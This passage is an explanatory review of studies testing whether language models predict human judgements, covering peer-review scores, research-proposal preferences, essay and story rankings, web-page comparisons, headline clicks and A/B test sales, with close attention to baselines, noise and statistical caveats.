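They also turned the scores into probabilities of acceptance and computed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected). Predicting 50% for every paper gives 0.250. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did modestly better, at 0.215. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 0.238 and GPT-5.5 got 0.243, so their predictions were little help in judging any single paper's chances.

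The test statistics that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez report can also be converted to an AUROC. They fit a sample of about 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, not the stated 200 and 100. Assuming the smaller sample, the AUROC was 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human reviewers' averages reached 0.92, but they aren't a fair baseline because the conference used those same reviews to make its decisions.

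Both studies may also have made the task easier than real reviewing. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had to remove decision information from the PDFs, which suggests that the models were given later versions of the papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues similarly removed authors' names and the conference watermark. If authors had already revised accepted papers in response to reviews, the models received better versions than the reviewers did. Fichtl and colleagues avoided this by collecting submissions before revised versions appeared.

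### Can a constant score beat a reviewer?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on a different measure. For each of the 504 papers, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set aside one human reviewer and averaged the scores of the rest. They then measured how close the model and the held-out reviewer each came to that average, as

closeness = 1 − |score − average of the other reviewers|

with all scores converted to a range from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, compared with 0.835 for the held-out reviewer, 0.811 for GPT-5.5 and 0.791 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

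A program that gave every paper the same middling score, without reading any of them, would probably do about as well as the model, so this result is weak evidence that the model is a better reviewer than a person. Macharla Vasu and colleagues don't report that baseline, but we can estimate it from the spreads in the 50-paper sample. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a constant score of about 4.4 out of 10 would have a closeness of 0.88 to 0.89. The same calculation puts a held-out reviewer at 0.83 to 0.84, which matches the reported 0.835 and suggests the estimate is sound.

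Predicting the same score for every paper can be more accurate than using a held-out reviewer's score, because a constant adds no noise of its own. Both predictions are compared with the average of the other reviews, so both errors include the noise in that average. The reviewer's error also includes the noise in their own review, while the constant's error also includes the real differences between papers. The constant therefore has a lower squared error whenever the variance of those differences, Var(T), is smaller than the variance of the noise in a single review, Var(E). In the 50-paper sample, Var(T) was 0.83 and Var(E) was 2.78.

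The constant would be useless for choosing papers, since its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Claude's AUROC of 0.71 shows that its scores contain information about the papers, but their closeness to human scores mainly shows that they were at about the right level. On the original papers, its scores averaged 4.68, not far from what people would give. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.55 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 5.29, which helps explain why they did worse.

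### Inflated and compressed scores

Many models give papers far higher scores than human reviewers do. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, the human average was 4.3, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8 and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL both averaged 7.9.

A model can score papers too generously and still rank them much as human reviewers do. GPT-5's scores were inflated, but they correlated with the human averages at 0.62, and noise in those averages limits the correlation to about 0.73. Llama's and Qwen's scores were almost unrelated to the human ones, with correlations of −0.01 and 0.13. Qwen gave accepted papers an average of 7.95 and rejected papers 7.86, so an editor could learn little from its scores however she adjusted them.

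Prompts can remove score inflation fairly easily. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tested ten versions of a reviewing prompt with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. One version added guidance from area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, to be selective and choose the lower rating when undecided. Another added typical past scores and told the model to form a preliminary rating, then usually lower it by about a point.

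| | Average excess over human score | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Before area-chair guidance | 1.460 | 0.377 |
| With area-chair guidance | 0.199 | 0.387 |
| With past scores and instructions to mark down | 0.052 | 0.321 |

The guidance also cut the typical error on a single paper from 1.577 to 0.942 points, but it barely improved the order of the papers. The prompt that brought the average score closest to the human average made the order worse. An editor could correct the model's scores in a similar way without a prompt, by multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding a second constant, and their order would stay the same. Matching the average human score is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell good papers from bad.

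The rank correlation of 0.38 is well below GPT-5's 0.60 on the 50 papers. The model, the year and the prompt all differ, and a correlation from 50 papers is imprecise. The result from the larger sample is also uncertain, because the ICLR 2024 reviews were public long before DeepSeek-V3.2 appeared and the model may have seen some of them in training.

Applying the same correction to all papers can also leave errors in particular groups of papers. Qin and colleagues matched the overall average and spread of scores from each of four models (DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to the human ones, but differences between research areas remained. Relative to people, all four models also tended to give higher scores to papers with longer titles and lower scores to papers with more formulas. These are associations after statistical adjustment, so they don't show that a longer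 title would raise a score.

Not every model inflates its scores. GPT-5.5's average of 3.55 on the 504 papers was probably below the human average, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored oral papers significantly lower than people did. Compression, or using only a narrow part of the scale, is more common than inflation. None of the three models in the 300-paper study gave a 0 or a 10, although people gave both.

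Some compression is reasonable in a forecast. A forecaster who is unsure about a paper should predict a score near the average, because extreme predictions produce large errors when they are wrong. The best forecasts will therefore vary less than the human scores. But compressed scores can't reproduce the range of opinion among reviewers, and they make the strongest papers hard to pick out.

Compression also appears in social science. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) used 57 working papers that The Unjournal, an open evaluation platform, had paid experts to review. The experts gave each paper a percentile rating, with an uncertainty range, on each of seven criteria. Six models then received the same guidelines and the paper's PDF in a single prompt. The best model, GPT-5 Pro, agreed with the experts on the ranking of overall quality at least as well as the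 experts agreed with each other.

*Public Research Evaluation*, an undated set of interim results from the same project, covers 40 papers and shows that agreement between the model and humans depends heavily on how it is measured. GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings and a Pearson correlation of 0.43. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and also falls when one rater scores consistently higher than the other, was only 0.12. The model's ratings were off by 12.6 percentile points on average. Such ratings could help someone choose which of several papers to read first, but they are not reliable enough to show whether a paper belongs in the top tenth.

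### Writing style

Macharla Vasu and colleagues designed the 504-paper study mainly to test whether a paper's style changes its score. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in four ways while keeping every claim, number and citation. One version was cautious, with 13.6 hedges (such as "may" or "suggests") per 1,000 words, and another was confident, with 0.8. The other two imitated native and non-native academic English, both without grammatical errors. Six models reviewed each version separately.

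All six models preferred the confident version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%, with ties on the rest. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, 21.0% of papers would have passed only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the weakest preference, scoring the confident version higher for 36% of papers and the cautious version higher for 27%. Confident wording also raised the models' ratings for soundness, significance and evidence, so it improved their assessment of the science and not just of the writing.

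Macharla Vasu and colleagues' other tests point more towards a penalty for hedging than towards their conclusion that models reward confident rhetoric. The original papers had only 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, so the cautious versions differed much more from normal writing than the confident ones did. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, by about a tenth of a point, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them below. Adding emphatic words such as "clearly" to the cautious papers lowered their scores further. Authors therefore have little to gain from sounding surer than they already do, though they may lose by hedging heavily.

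The penalty may not be a mistake, since a reader could reasonably give less credit to a result that "may suggest" something than to one that "shows" it, even if the numbers are the same. No people reviewed the rewritten papers, so the experiment can't show whether human reviewers would react differently.

The six models gave native and non-native versions almost the same scores, and none showed a significant preference. The test could have detected one, because when Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the native version 4.3 times as often as the non-native one. Human reviewers may do worse, since the researchers cite preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when it reads as non-native.

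Random variation affected the scores more than native style did. Gemini 3.5 Flash put these two versions on opposite sides of the threshold for 22% of papers, but the changes went equally in both directions. When it scored the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Finding the flaw a reviewer would find

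A model can predict the average score well without identifying what is wrong with a paper. Suppose a paper's system was accidentally tested on data also used to train it. Three reviewers miss this and give the paper a 6. The fourth notices and gives it a 2, so the average is 5. A model that gives a 5 and vaguely criticizes the limited experiments has predicted the average exactly. Another model identifies the error, gives the paper a 2 and is off by three points. The first model would do better on a measure based on average scores, even though an editor would want the second.

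Adding reviewers makes their average score easier to predict, but not their criticisms. If four reviewers each notice a different problem, the combined list has four problems, and it is still hard to predict what a fifth reviewer will notice.

Fichtl and colleagues checked how many of the weaknesses human reviewers raised were also raised by each model. GPT-5 raised 52% of them for ICLR papers and 33% for *Nature Communications* papers, about twice the share that a single human reviewer reached. Its ICLR reviews were also much longer, averaging 3,447 words compared with 454 for people. Across the reviews, the median number of separate concerns was 36 for GPT-5 and 11 for people. When the researchers limited each review to the number of weaknesses a typical human reviewer of that paper would list, GPT-5's advantage largely disappeared.

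The longer list may still be useful, because GPT-5 was better at finding the more important problems. It raised 46% of the human concerns classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended changes and 12% of the minor ones. Measuring overlap can't show whether the concerns that only the model raised were real problems that people had missed, or were wrong or trivial.

Models and people also emphasise different things. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses listed in model and human reviews into 14 themes by similarity of meaning. The models' reviews more often included the complaint that a paper hadn't compared its method with enough existing ones, while people more often asked about computing costs. In the reviews that Fichtl and colleagues studied, the models' reviews tended to include requests for more experiments or analyses, while people more often asked for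 clarifications or changes to the text. A request for another comparison fits almost any machine-learning paper, so a model can generate one without finding anything specific to the paper under review.

Reviewers miss errors, so agreeing with reviewers wouldn't prove that a model can find errors. A direct test needs papers with known mistakes. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite a 2025 study that ran such a test, in which even the strongest reasoning models found only a small fraction of confirmed critical errors.

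### Judging proposals before the work is done

A proposal has no results to check, so a reviewer has to predict whether the research would be worth doing. TASTE tests whether models share experienced researchers' judgement on this. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, the model must pick the one a researcher preferred.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals. They first gave it 93 proposals by human researchers and asked what questions might have motivated them. They discarded weak questions and added some of their own, which left 45, and the model wrote three proposals for each. Four researchers then scored each proposal from 1 (a typical model's idea) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

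Next, the four researchers split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and everyone could then revise their scores. To see whether this helped, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who hadn't joined that discussion. The table shows how often they agreed about proposals written for the same question.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
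|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% to 68% through discussion and confidence filtering together. But agreement across all labels fell slightly after discussion. It rose only where researchers were strongly confident, by nine points to 68%, and that sample was small, so the gain could be partly chance.

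The discussions also showed why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from judgements made after discussion, keeping only those in which the researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They allowed pairs of proposals written for different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

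They estimated human accuracy on these pairs at 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so for each proposal they drew a score at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. Inconsistent use of the scale probably makes this estimate a little low. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. But they used the same data to choose their filters and to measure agreement, which may make the estimate a little high.

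The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The other 18 scored within the range that guessing could produce. With only 92 pairs, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would be expected to score close to 60%. On its own, Fable 5's result is therefore weak evidence of skill. But its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which makes luck alone a less likely explanation.

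Poor results on pairs that shared a question lowered Fable 5's overall accuracy. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions, but its overall accuracy implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question. Baig and colleagues had told both people and models to judge the idea, not how well it answered the question, yet 42% of the models' explanations for these pairs relied on the question. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, though on 18 pairs that is only about three more correct answers.

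The labels may also reflect a few people's taste. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and that researcher and two others together supplied 79. A model could disagree with those three and still agree with many others in the field, although the 77% shows that their colleagues in the study mostly shared these preferences.

One reader also objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not, even though people agreed no more often than chance unless they had discussed the proposals and were strongly confident. One of the researchers replied that letting a model reason for longer is a fairer equivalent than staging a debate between models, but accepted that it might be more precise to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader noted that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the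 discussion, and that the models had no web search. The 77% and the 60% therefore both describe quick judgements, and nobody knows how the gap would change if people and models had a day to read the related work.

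## Can a model predict which essay or web page people will prefer?

A conference paper gets about four reviews, but an essay on a popular blog may have dozens of raters, and a web page thousands of visitors. The average response is less noisy with more people, so a model could in principle predict it better for an audience than for a few reviewers. In practice, models predict an audience's opinions fairly well but its buying decisions much less well.

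### Fifty-seven contest essays

In 2025, the blog Astral Codex Ten held a contest for reviews of anything except books, and its readers rated the entries. In *I’ve Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*, the blogger philosophybear had two models score 57 of the entries and compared their scores with the readers' ranking.

The models were Claude Haiku, which is small and cheap, and the larger Claude Opus. Each prompt contained two essays and told the model to score both from 0 to 10, with 5 for a typical entry. Every essay appeared in ten pairs, each time with a different essay, and was shown first in five of them and second in the other five. Its final score was the average of its ten scores. In an earlier version, the models only chose the better essay, but they chose the first one too often, and a choice doesn't show how far apart the two essays are.

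The average of the two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of r puts a share of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of random pairs in the right order, which comes to about 78% here. Four of the five contest finalists in the sample were also in the models' top five. The fifth, an essay on early clinical trials, came 19th, and philosophybear suspects that the blog's many medical readers liked it more than a general audience would.

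Averaging the two models' predictions helped a good deal, apparently because the models rank essays differently. Opus tended to rank essays with an odd premise or an unusual form higher than Haiku did. Readers' rankings were closer to Haiku's for unusual forms and somewhat closer to Opus's for odd premises.

To correct for noise in the readers' scores, philosophybear raised the correlation to 0.80, citing an average of 32 readers per essay and a reliability of 0.5 in similar tasks. If 0.5 is the reliability of a single reader's score, the average of 32 readers' scores has a reliability of 0.97, and the corrected correlation is 0.77. A corrected correlation of 0.80 would require a single-reader reliability of about 0.22, which is close to the 0.23 estimated above for conference reviewers, so 0.80 may still be about right.

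### Asking for the readers' verdict

These first prompts asked about quality and did not mention the readers. In a further run, philosophybear told Opus to predict how each essay would do with this blog's readers, not to judge its quality. Opus first wrote about 120 words on how they would receive each essay, then gave the scores. These scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the readers' ranking.

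The gain is uncertain. When philosophybear compared the predictions with Opus's own quality scores, the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p was about 0.1), and the result depended on the method of analysis. Even a real improvement could have come from the extra reasoning, because Opus wrote before making its predictions but not before giving its quality scores.

Opus's predictions also seem to have relied on a stereotype of the readers. Another model, Claude Sonnet, rated how stereotypically masculine or feminine each essay was. Opus tended to predict that readers would prefer the more masculine essays (a correlation of about 0.35), but the readers' actual ranking had no relation to these ratings. Opus's own quality scores had no detectable relation to them either, so the preference appeared only when Opus was predicting the readers' ranking. This was one of many exploratory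 comparisons, and philosophybear offers it as an idea for further research.

Philosophybear estimated that the prediction was as good a guide to an essay's true score as the average of about eight randomly chosen readers. This figure depends heavily on how reliable a single reader is. If that reliability is 0.5, the prediction is only as good as the average of about two readers, and if it is 0.22, about ten.

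The correlation of 0.76 is also imprecise. With 57 essays, its 95% interval would be roughly 0.62 to 0.85 even if every rank were exact, but philosophybear knew only a range of places for 27 of them. The finalists shared places 1 to 5, for example, and the twenty essays from outside the contest's top 50 shared places 38 to 57. The sample also left out the contest's winners, because they were too long or their authors had withdrawn them. These included the essays on Joan of Arc and Alpha School that head the list in Astral Codex Ten's *Non-Book Review Contest 2025 Winners*.

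Some decisions came after the first results. Once each model had done well alone, philosophybear thought of averaging the two. Then, while asking Opus to defend one low score, philosophybear found that the essay's file contained four essays run together. A search turned up 14 faulty files, and philosophybear reran those essays. Correcting the files was clearly right, but we could be more confident in the exact figure if philosophybear had fixed the plan in advance.

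The models might also have seen the results in training, since the contest was over. Philosophybear thinks this unlikely, because automated tools couldn't retrieve the essays and Opus's written predictions never mentioned the outcome. Forecasting an unfinished contest would rule this out, and philosophybear planned to do so for the blog's next book review contest. In August 2026, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) was still releasing that year's finalists, with the readers' vote to follow. No results from the planned forecast appear to be public yet.

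### Votes on short stories

A much larger test used stories from a Reddit forum where members write fiction from prompts and vote on one another's work. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,480 pairs of stories, asked models which story in each pair was better, and compared the models' choices with the votes.

Vote counts are a poor measure of quality unless the pairs are chosen carefully, because a story posted earlier has more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the story with more votes was posted later, and required at least ten votes for each story and a clear gap in votes. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The rules also mattered for training. A small model trained without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the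 test, and one trained without the length rule levelled off at 70% and mostly picked the longer story.

The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 43,827 older pairs agreed on 78%. Another trained model, which had to write out its reasons first, agreed on only 72%, so explaining its literary preferences seems to have made it less accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an early 2025 model, and newer judges may have closed the five-point gap.

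The trained model's 78% accuracy on forum votes doesn't guarantee similar accuracy with other readers, because it may have learned the taste of one forum. Fein and colleagues used the model to pick the best and worst of a set of new stories written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then showed the pairs to 46 people recruited online. These people preferred the model's choice 56.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the drop could come from disagreement among the people or from the switch to machine-written stories.

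### Comparing two working web pages

Web pages are harder to judge than stories because they have to function as well as be readable. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge them, using 654 pairs of pages. Models had built both pages in each pair from the same request, such as a page for book reviews. The requests came from users of a public comparison site, who said which page they preferred.

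The researchers first had two experts judge 100 pairs afresh. The experts agreed with each other on 65% of pairs and with the original users on 53%. To get more consistent labels, the researchers wrote a rubric tree for each request. Its three main branches cover whether the page does what the user intended, whether its fixed content is good, and whether it responds correctly when someone uses it. Each branch divides into smaller requirements, down to yes-or-no tests. For a book-review page, one test might be whether clicking the fourth star records a rating of four. The test results combine into a score for each branch and for the whole page.

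| Who agreed with whom | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Experts and original users, no rubric | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two experts, human-written rubric | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Experts, model-written rubric | 90.0% | 95.1% |

The rubric raised agreement between the experts from 65% to 92%, mostly by helping them agree on when two pages were equally good. When both experts named a winner, they already agreed 91.3% of the time without a rubric. Model-written rubric trees worked almost as well as human-written ones, and the team used them to label the rest of the benchmark.

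The trees made the labels more reliable, but not necessarily closer to what users wanted. A user might have chosen a page because it was beautiful, even though it failed two of the yes-or-no tests. A model that does well on this benchmark is good at predicting which page experts will prefer when they follow a rubric, but it could be worse at predicting which page the people who asked for them would prefer.

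The best model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the final labels on 70.3% of pairs, compared with 84.6% for people. Several other models came within a few points of it. GPT-4.1 reached only 60.9% when it scored each page separately instead of comparing the two directly. It relied mostly on the source code, reaching 69.6% with the code alone and 60.6% with a screenshot alone, although an ordinary visitor sees only the rendered page.

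Li and colleagues traced many of the remaining errors in WebDevJudge to two weaknesses. One is failing to recognise that two features do the same job. In one case, the rubric required a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", and the page labelled the same row "Presentation". The instructions allowed different wording, and a person accepted the page, but a model reading the code and an agent using the page both rejected it.

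The judges' other weakness is checking whether a feature works. The researchers recorded whether each of 502 features worked and asked the judges to decide. GPT-4.1, which read only the code, correctly recognised 90.0% of the working features, but 28% of the features it approved were broken. It would find code for a button and assume the button worked. An agent that clicked through the page was wrong about only 18% of the features it approved, but it recognised just 70.3% of the working ones because it sometimes failed to operate a page and concluded that the page was broken. Both were right about 75% of the time overall. Combining them, so that an interactive feature passed if either judge approved it, raised GPT-4.1's agreement on whole pages only from 65.0% to 66.2%.

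### Which headline gets more clicks

The people in these studies gave their opinions when asked or by voting. Clicks are evidence of revealed preference, which is preference inferred from what people do. The largest public collection of click data comes from the news site Upworthy. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy tested several headlines for the same article by showing them to visitors at random and counting clicks.

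*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) tested whether models could pick the headline with the highest click rate in 17,681 of these tests. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. GPT-3.5 did about as well as guessing, and GPT-4 reached 38% to 40%, depending on the prompt. Adding examples of past winners to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by about two points at most. Accuracy was not significantly lower when the examples named the wrong winner, so GPT-4 probably learned little from them about what readers click on. After training on thousands of past tests, a simple regression reached about 46% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about 47%. In a survey using pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates, people did not do significantly better than guessing.

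Noise in the tests also limits these scores. The average headline had about 3,590 views and 48 clicks. Chance typically shifts a count of 48 by about 7, or 14%, so the headline with the most clicks is often not the one readers would click most in a longer test.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, reduced this problem by taking from each test one pair of headlines with significantly different click rates. They trained on tests from before October 2014 and evaluated on later ones. They also left out a period when Upworthy's random assignment was faulty. The table shows how often each method picked the better headline in a pair and, where they measured it, how often it found the best headline in a whole test.

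| Method | Better headline of a pair | Best headline of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% | |
| Classifier using word frequencies, trained on clicks | 69.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% | |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% | 46.1% |

The same trained model is 86.5% accurate on one measure and 46.1% accurate on the other. The second figure is almost the same as Ye and colleagues found two years earlier, although the two teams split the data differently. Much of the apparent progress therefore comes from using pairs with a clear winner.

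Training still raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on those pairs from little better than chance to well above that of Opus 5.5, a far stronger model. Opus 5.5 was even slightly less accurate than a simple classifier trained on numerical summaries of the headlines' meaning from about 5,000 pairs. The untrained models fell short mainly because they lacked information about what these readers click on.

The models err partly because they misjudge particular features. When asked, Qwen3-8B favoured headlines that included a question, but on Upworthy questions reduced clicks. In one test, 0.27% of viewers clicked a headline about Batman's trauma that ended in a question, while 1.20% clicked a plain statement about the same article. Both Qwen3-8B and Opus 5.5 chose the question. Jung and An picked this pair because both models got it wrong, so it doesn't show how common the error is. A model can also misjudge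 the size of an effect even when it predicts the direction correctly. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), GPT-4o mini predicted that a question would lower the click rate by 0.045 percentage points, but the actual drop was 0.116 points.

Training on behaviour doesn't always help this much. Jung and An found that training improved predictions of likes on short videos by 20 points over asking a model. For clicks on news articles, the trained model only matched a model that was asked after being given the reader's history. All the methods that relied on text stayed close to chance when predicting how long people watched a video.

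### Which web page sells more

A purchase depends less directly on the text than a click does, and the evidence on purchases is weaker. Dooskin ran the most detailed study, on 330 A/B tests from the library of an agency that helps websites sell more. Gemini 3 Flash looked at screenshots of both pages and voted 16 to 20 times on each test, with the pages in both orders. Squoosh, the company behind the study, sells predictions of this kind. But it pre-registered much of the work, fixing its hypotheses and decision rules before seeing the results, and it published many findings that don't help its sales.

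Over all 330 tests, Cohen's kappa between the model's verdicts and the recorded winners was 0.14 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.25), slightly better than chance. In many of the tests, the difference between the pages was not statistically significant, so the recorded winner might not have been the better page. On the 150 significant tests, kappa was 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26), which is consistent with either no skill or a modest amount.

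Using a larger model didn't improve the predictions. On the 159 tests that both models judged, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.18 and the cheaper Flash had 0.21, and the interval for the difference ruled out a large advantage for either. Rewriting the prompt didn't improve the predictions either. A rule based on which kinds of change had usually won in other tests had a kappa of only 0.02.

The model seemed to do better when its votes were lopsided. In about half of the tests, the winning page led by at least 60% of the votes, and kappa was 0.31 on the significant tests among them. But Dooskin had compared several thresholds on the same data, which makes a lucky result more likely. A pre-registered check on 109 other tests used only unanimous votes, and kappa was −0.10, as worked out in the first section. The check didn't confirm the skill, but it was too small to rule it out, because it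 covered only 33 unanimous calls and Dooskin estimated that about 140 were needed.

The company's results that count against its own product are the most credible, because it had no reason to exaggerate them. Its later claims are much more favorable. *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new Squoosh model, trained on records of people browsing, correctly classified 84.0% of 318 private A/B tests as a win for the old page, a win for the new page or inconclusive. The best general-purpose model classified 61.6% correctly, and always choosing the new page would have been right 43.1% of the time. The Squoosh model's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.75, five times the figure for Gemini 3 Flash in the earlier study.

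There are good reasons for caution about this. Squoosh chose the tests and ran the evaluation, outsiders can't inspect the data, and nobody knows how many of the websites also appear in the training records. The model also identified 55 of the 68 inconclusive tests, even though whether a test is conclusive depends partly on luck, which no model can predict from the pages.

The model's forecasts of the percentage change in sales were off by 1.43 points on average, which raises a similar question. Suppose 5% of a site's visitors buy, and a test shows each of two pages to 50,000 people. Chance alone would make the measured change differ from the true one by about 2.2 points on average, so even a perfect forecast of the true change would miss the measured change by more than Squoosh's model did. The result is possible if most of the tests were much larger, but Pasula and colleagues don't say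 how large the tests were.

Independent evidence is scarce. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at a Toyota company, tested models on 300 pairs of page designs with winners from A/B tests. GPT-5 picked the winner 61.9% of the time on average, but its choice depended strongly on the order of the images. It was right 89.8% of the time when the winner came second and only 33.9% when the winner came first. GPT-5 was right in both orders on 31.1% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 26.4%, while guessing separately each time would give 25%.

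These figures imply that GPT-5 made the same choice in both orders on only about 38% of pairs, but was right on roughly four in five of those. Its stable choices may therefore be informative, as Dooskin's lopsided votes seemed to be. But their accuracy may instead reflect a bias in the collection, for instance if the newer page usually won and GPT-5 usually preferred newer designs.

Bougie and colleagues also trained their own model, PerceptUI, and report that it was right in both orders on 44.3% of pairs. They report that it was right 62.1% of the time when the winner came first and 86.4% when the winner came second. If those two figures describe the same pairs, the 44.3% can't be correct, because the model must have been right in both orders on at least 48.5%. The improvement may still be real, but its exact size is doubtful.

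Pasula and colleagues cite a separate study in which simulated users predicted the direction of 40 A/B tests with 75% to 90% accuracy, depending on the metric. With 40 tests, the 75% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points.

### Beliefs shared by the model and the label-maker

Gemini 3 Flash agreed slightly less with the significant test results than with all the results together, so it must have agreed more with the non-significant ones. This is surprising because a model with real skill would agree less with the non-significant results if they were simply noisier.

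Dooskin's explanation is that the agency's staff and the model share beliefs about what makes a page sell. The staff learned these beliefs in their trade, and the model learned them from the trade's published articles. When a result is unclear, the staff have some freedom in how they label it, and their beliefs can influence that choice.

Suppose both the staff and the model believe that short forms sell better than long ones, but length actually makes no difference. In 100 close tests, the short form comes out ahead in 50. The staff find these results convincing and record them all as wins. They find the other 50 surprising, so they record half of them and dismiss the rest as inconclusive. The short form is then the winner in 50 of the 75 close tests in the library. A model that always picks the short form will agree with 67% of the labels even though it can't predict anything. When a result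 is clear, the staff have little choice but to record what happened, so agreement falls to the model's real level of skill.

The gap between 0.14 and 0.11 is weak evidence for this, because both figures are uncertain and kappa also depends on how often each page wins. The old page won 20% of the significant tests and 30% of the others. A judge that picked the old page in 40% of the tests that page won and 25% of the tests it lost would be equally good in both groups, but its kappa would be 0.13 on the significant tests and 0.15 on the others. Part of the gap could therefore have arisen without any shared beliefs.

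There is better evidence that the judges agree with one another. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.74 with each other, but only about 0.2 with the test results. People also agreed with one another more than with the results. Dooskin asked fifteen specialists, each with at least two years' experience running A/B tests, to predict the outcomes of 50 significant tests. Their average kappa with one another was 0.53, but their kappa with the results was −0.03. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50.

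Such a belief can mislead the model. For example, many designers think that letting visitors try a product before signing up will win more customers. In one test, all 36 of the model's votes across two separate runs were for a page that let visitors do this, but the plain sign-up form won by a significant margin.

### Why opinions are easier to predict than purchases

An opinion about a page depends mostly on the page itself, which the model is also given. A purchase also depends on what the visitor came for, what the product costs elsewhere and whether they can afford it this week, none of which appears in a screenshot. The results of Jung and An fit this explanation, because a headline is nearly all that readers have to go on before clicking, while the time someone spends watching a video depends mainly on the video.

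Purchases are also rarer, and the differences between pages are smaller. Suppose 5% of the shoe shop's visitors buy from the old page and 5.25% would buy from the draft. If 10,000 people visit each page, the difference of 0.25 percentage points has a standard error of 0.31, so the draft will come out ahead only about 79% of the time. A model that predicted the true rates exactly would still name the wrong winner in about one test in five. But if 60% of visitors think the draft is better, a poll of 100 visitors will show a majority for it about 97% of the time.

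The choice of pages also affects how hard the prediction is. In WebDevJudge, one page may lack something the user asked for, and a careful judge can notice that. Companies rarely run an A/B test on a page they know is broken. They test changes that their own staff expect to work, and only 10% to 20% of such changes succeed at Google and Bing, according to figures Dooskin cites. A/B tests therefore cover the cases where informed opinion is least useful.

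A model can predict people's opinions better if it has learned the beliefs behind them, whether or not those beliefs are true. A model trained on the same advice a designer has read will often pick the page the designer prefers. Customers haven't read that advice, and their purchases may not follow it. A model that perfectly imitated Dooskin's fifteen specialists would predict other specialists' opinions fairly well, but would do no better than a coin toss at predicting which page sells.

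## Can a model tell from a written specification what its author wants?

A model that follows a written specification still has to predict how the author will judge the result, because authors leave a lot out, whether they write a one-line request or a hundred-page document. Their verdicts ought to be easier to predict than those of readers and shoppers, who don't tell a model in advance what they want.

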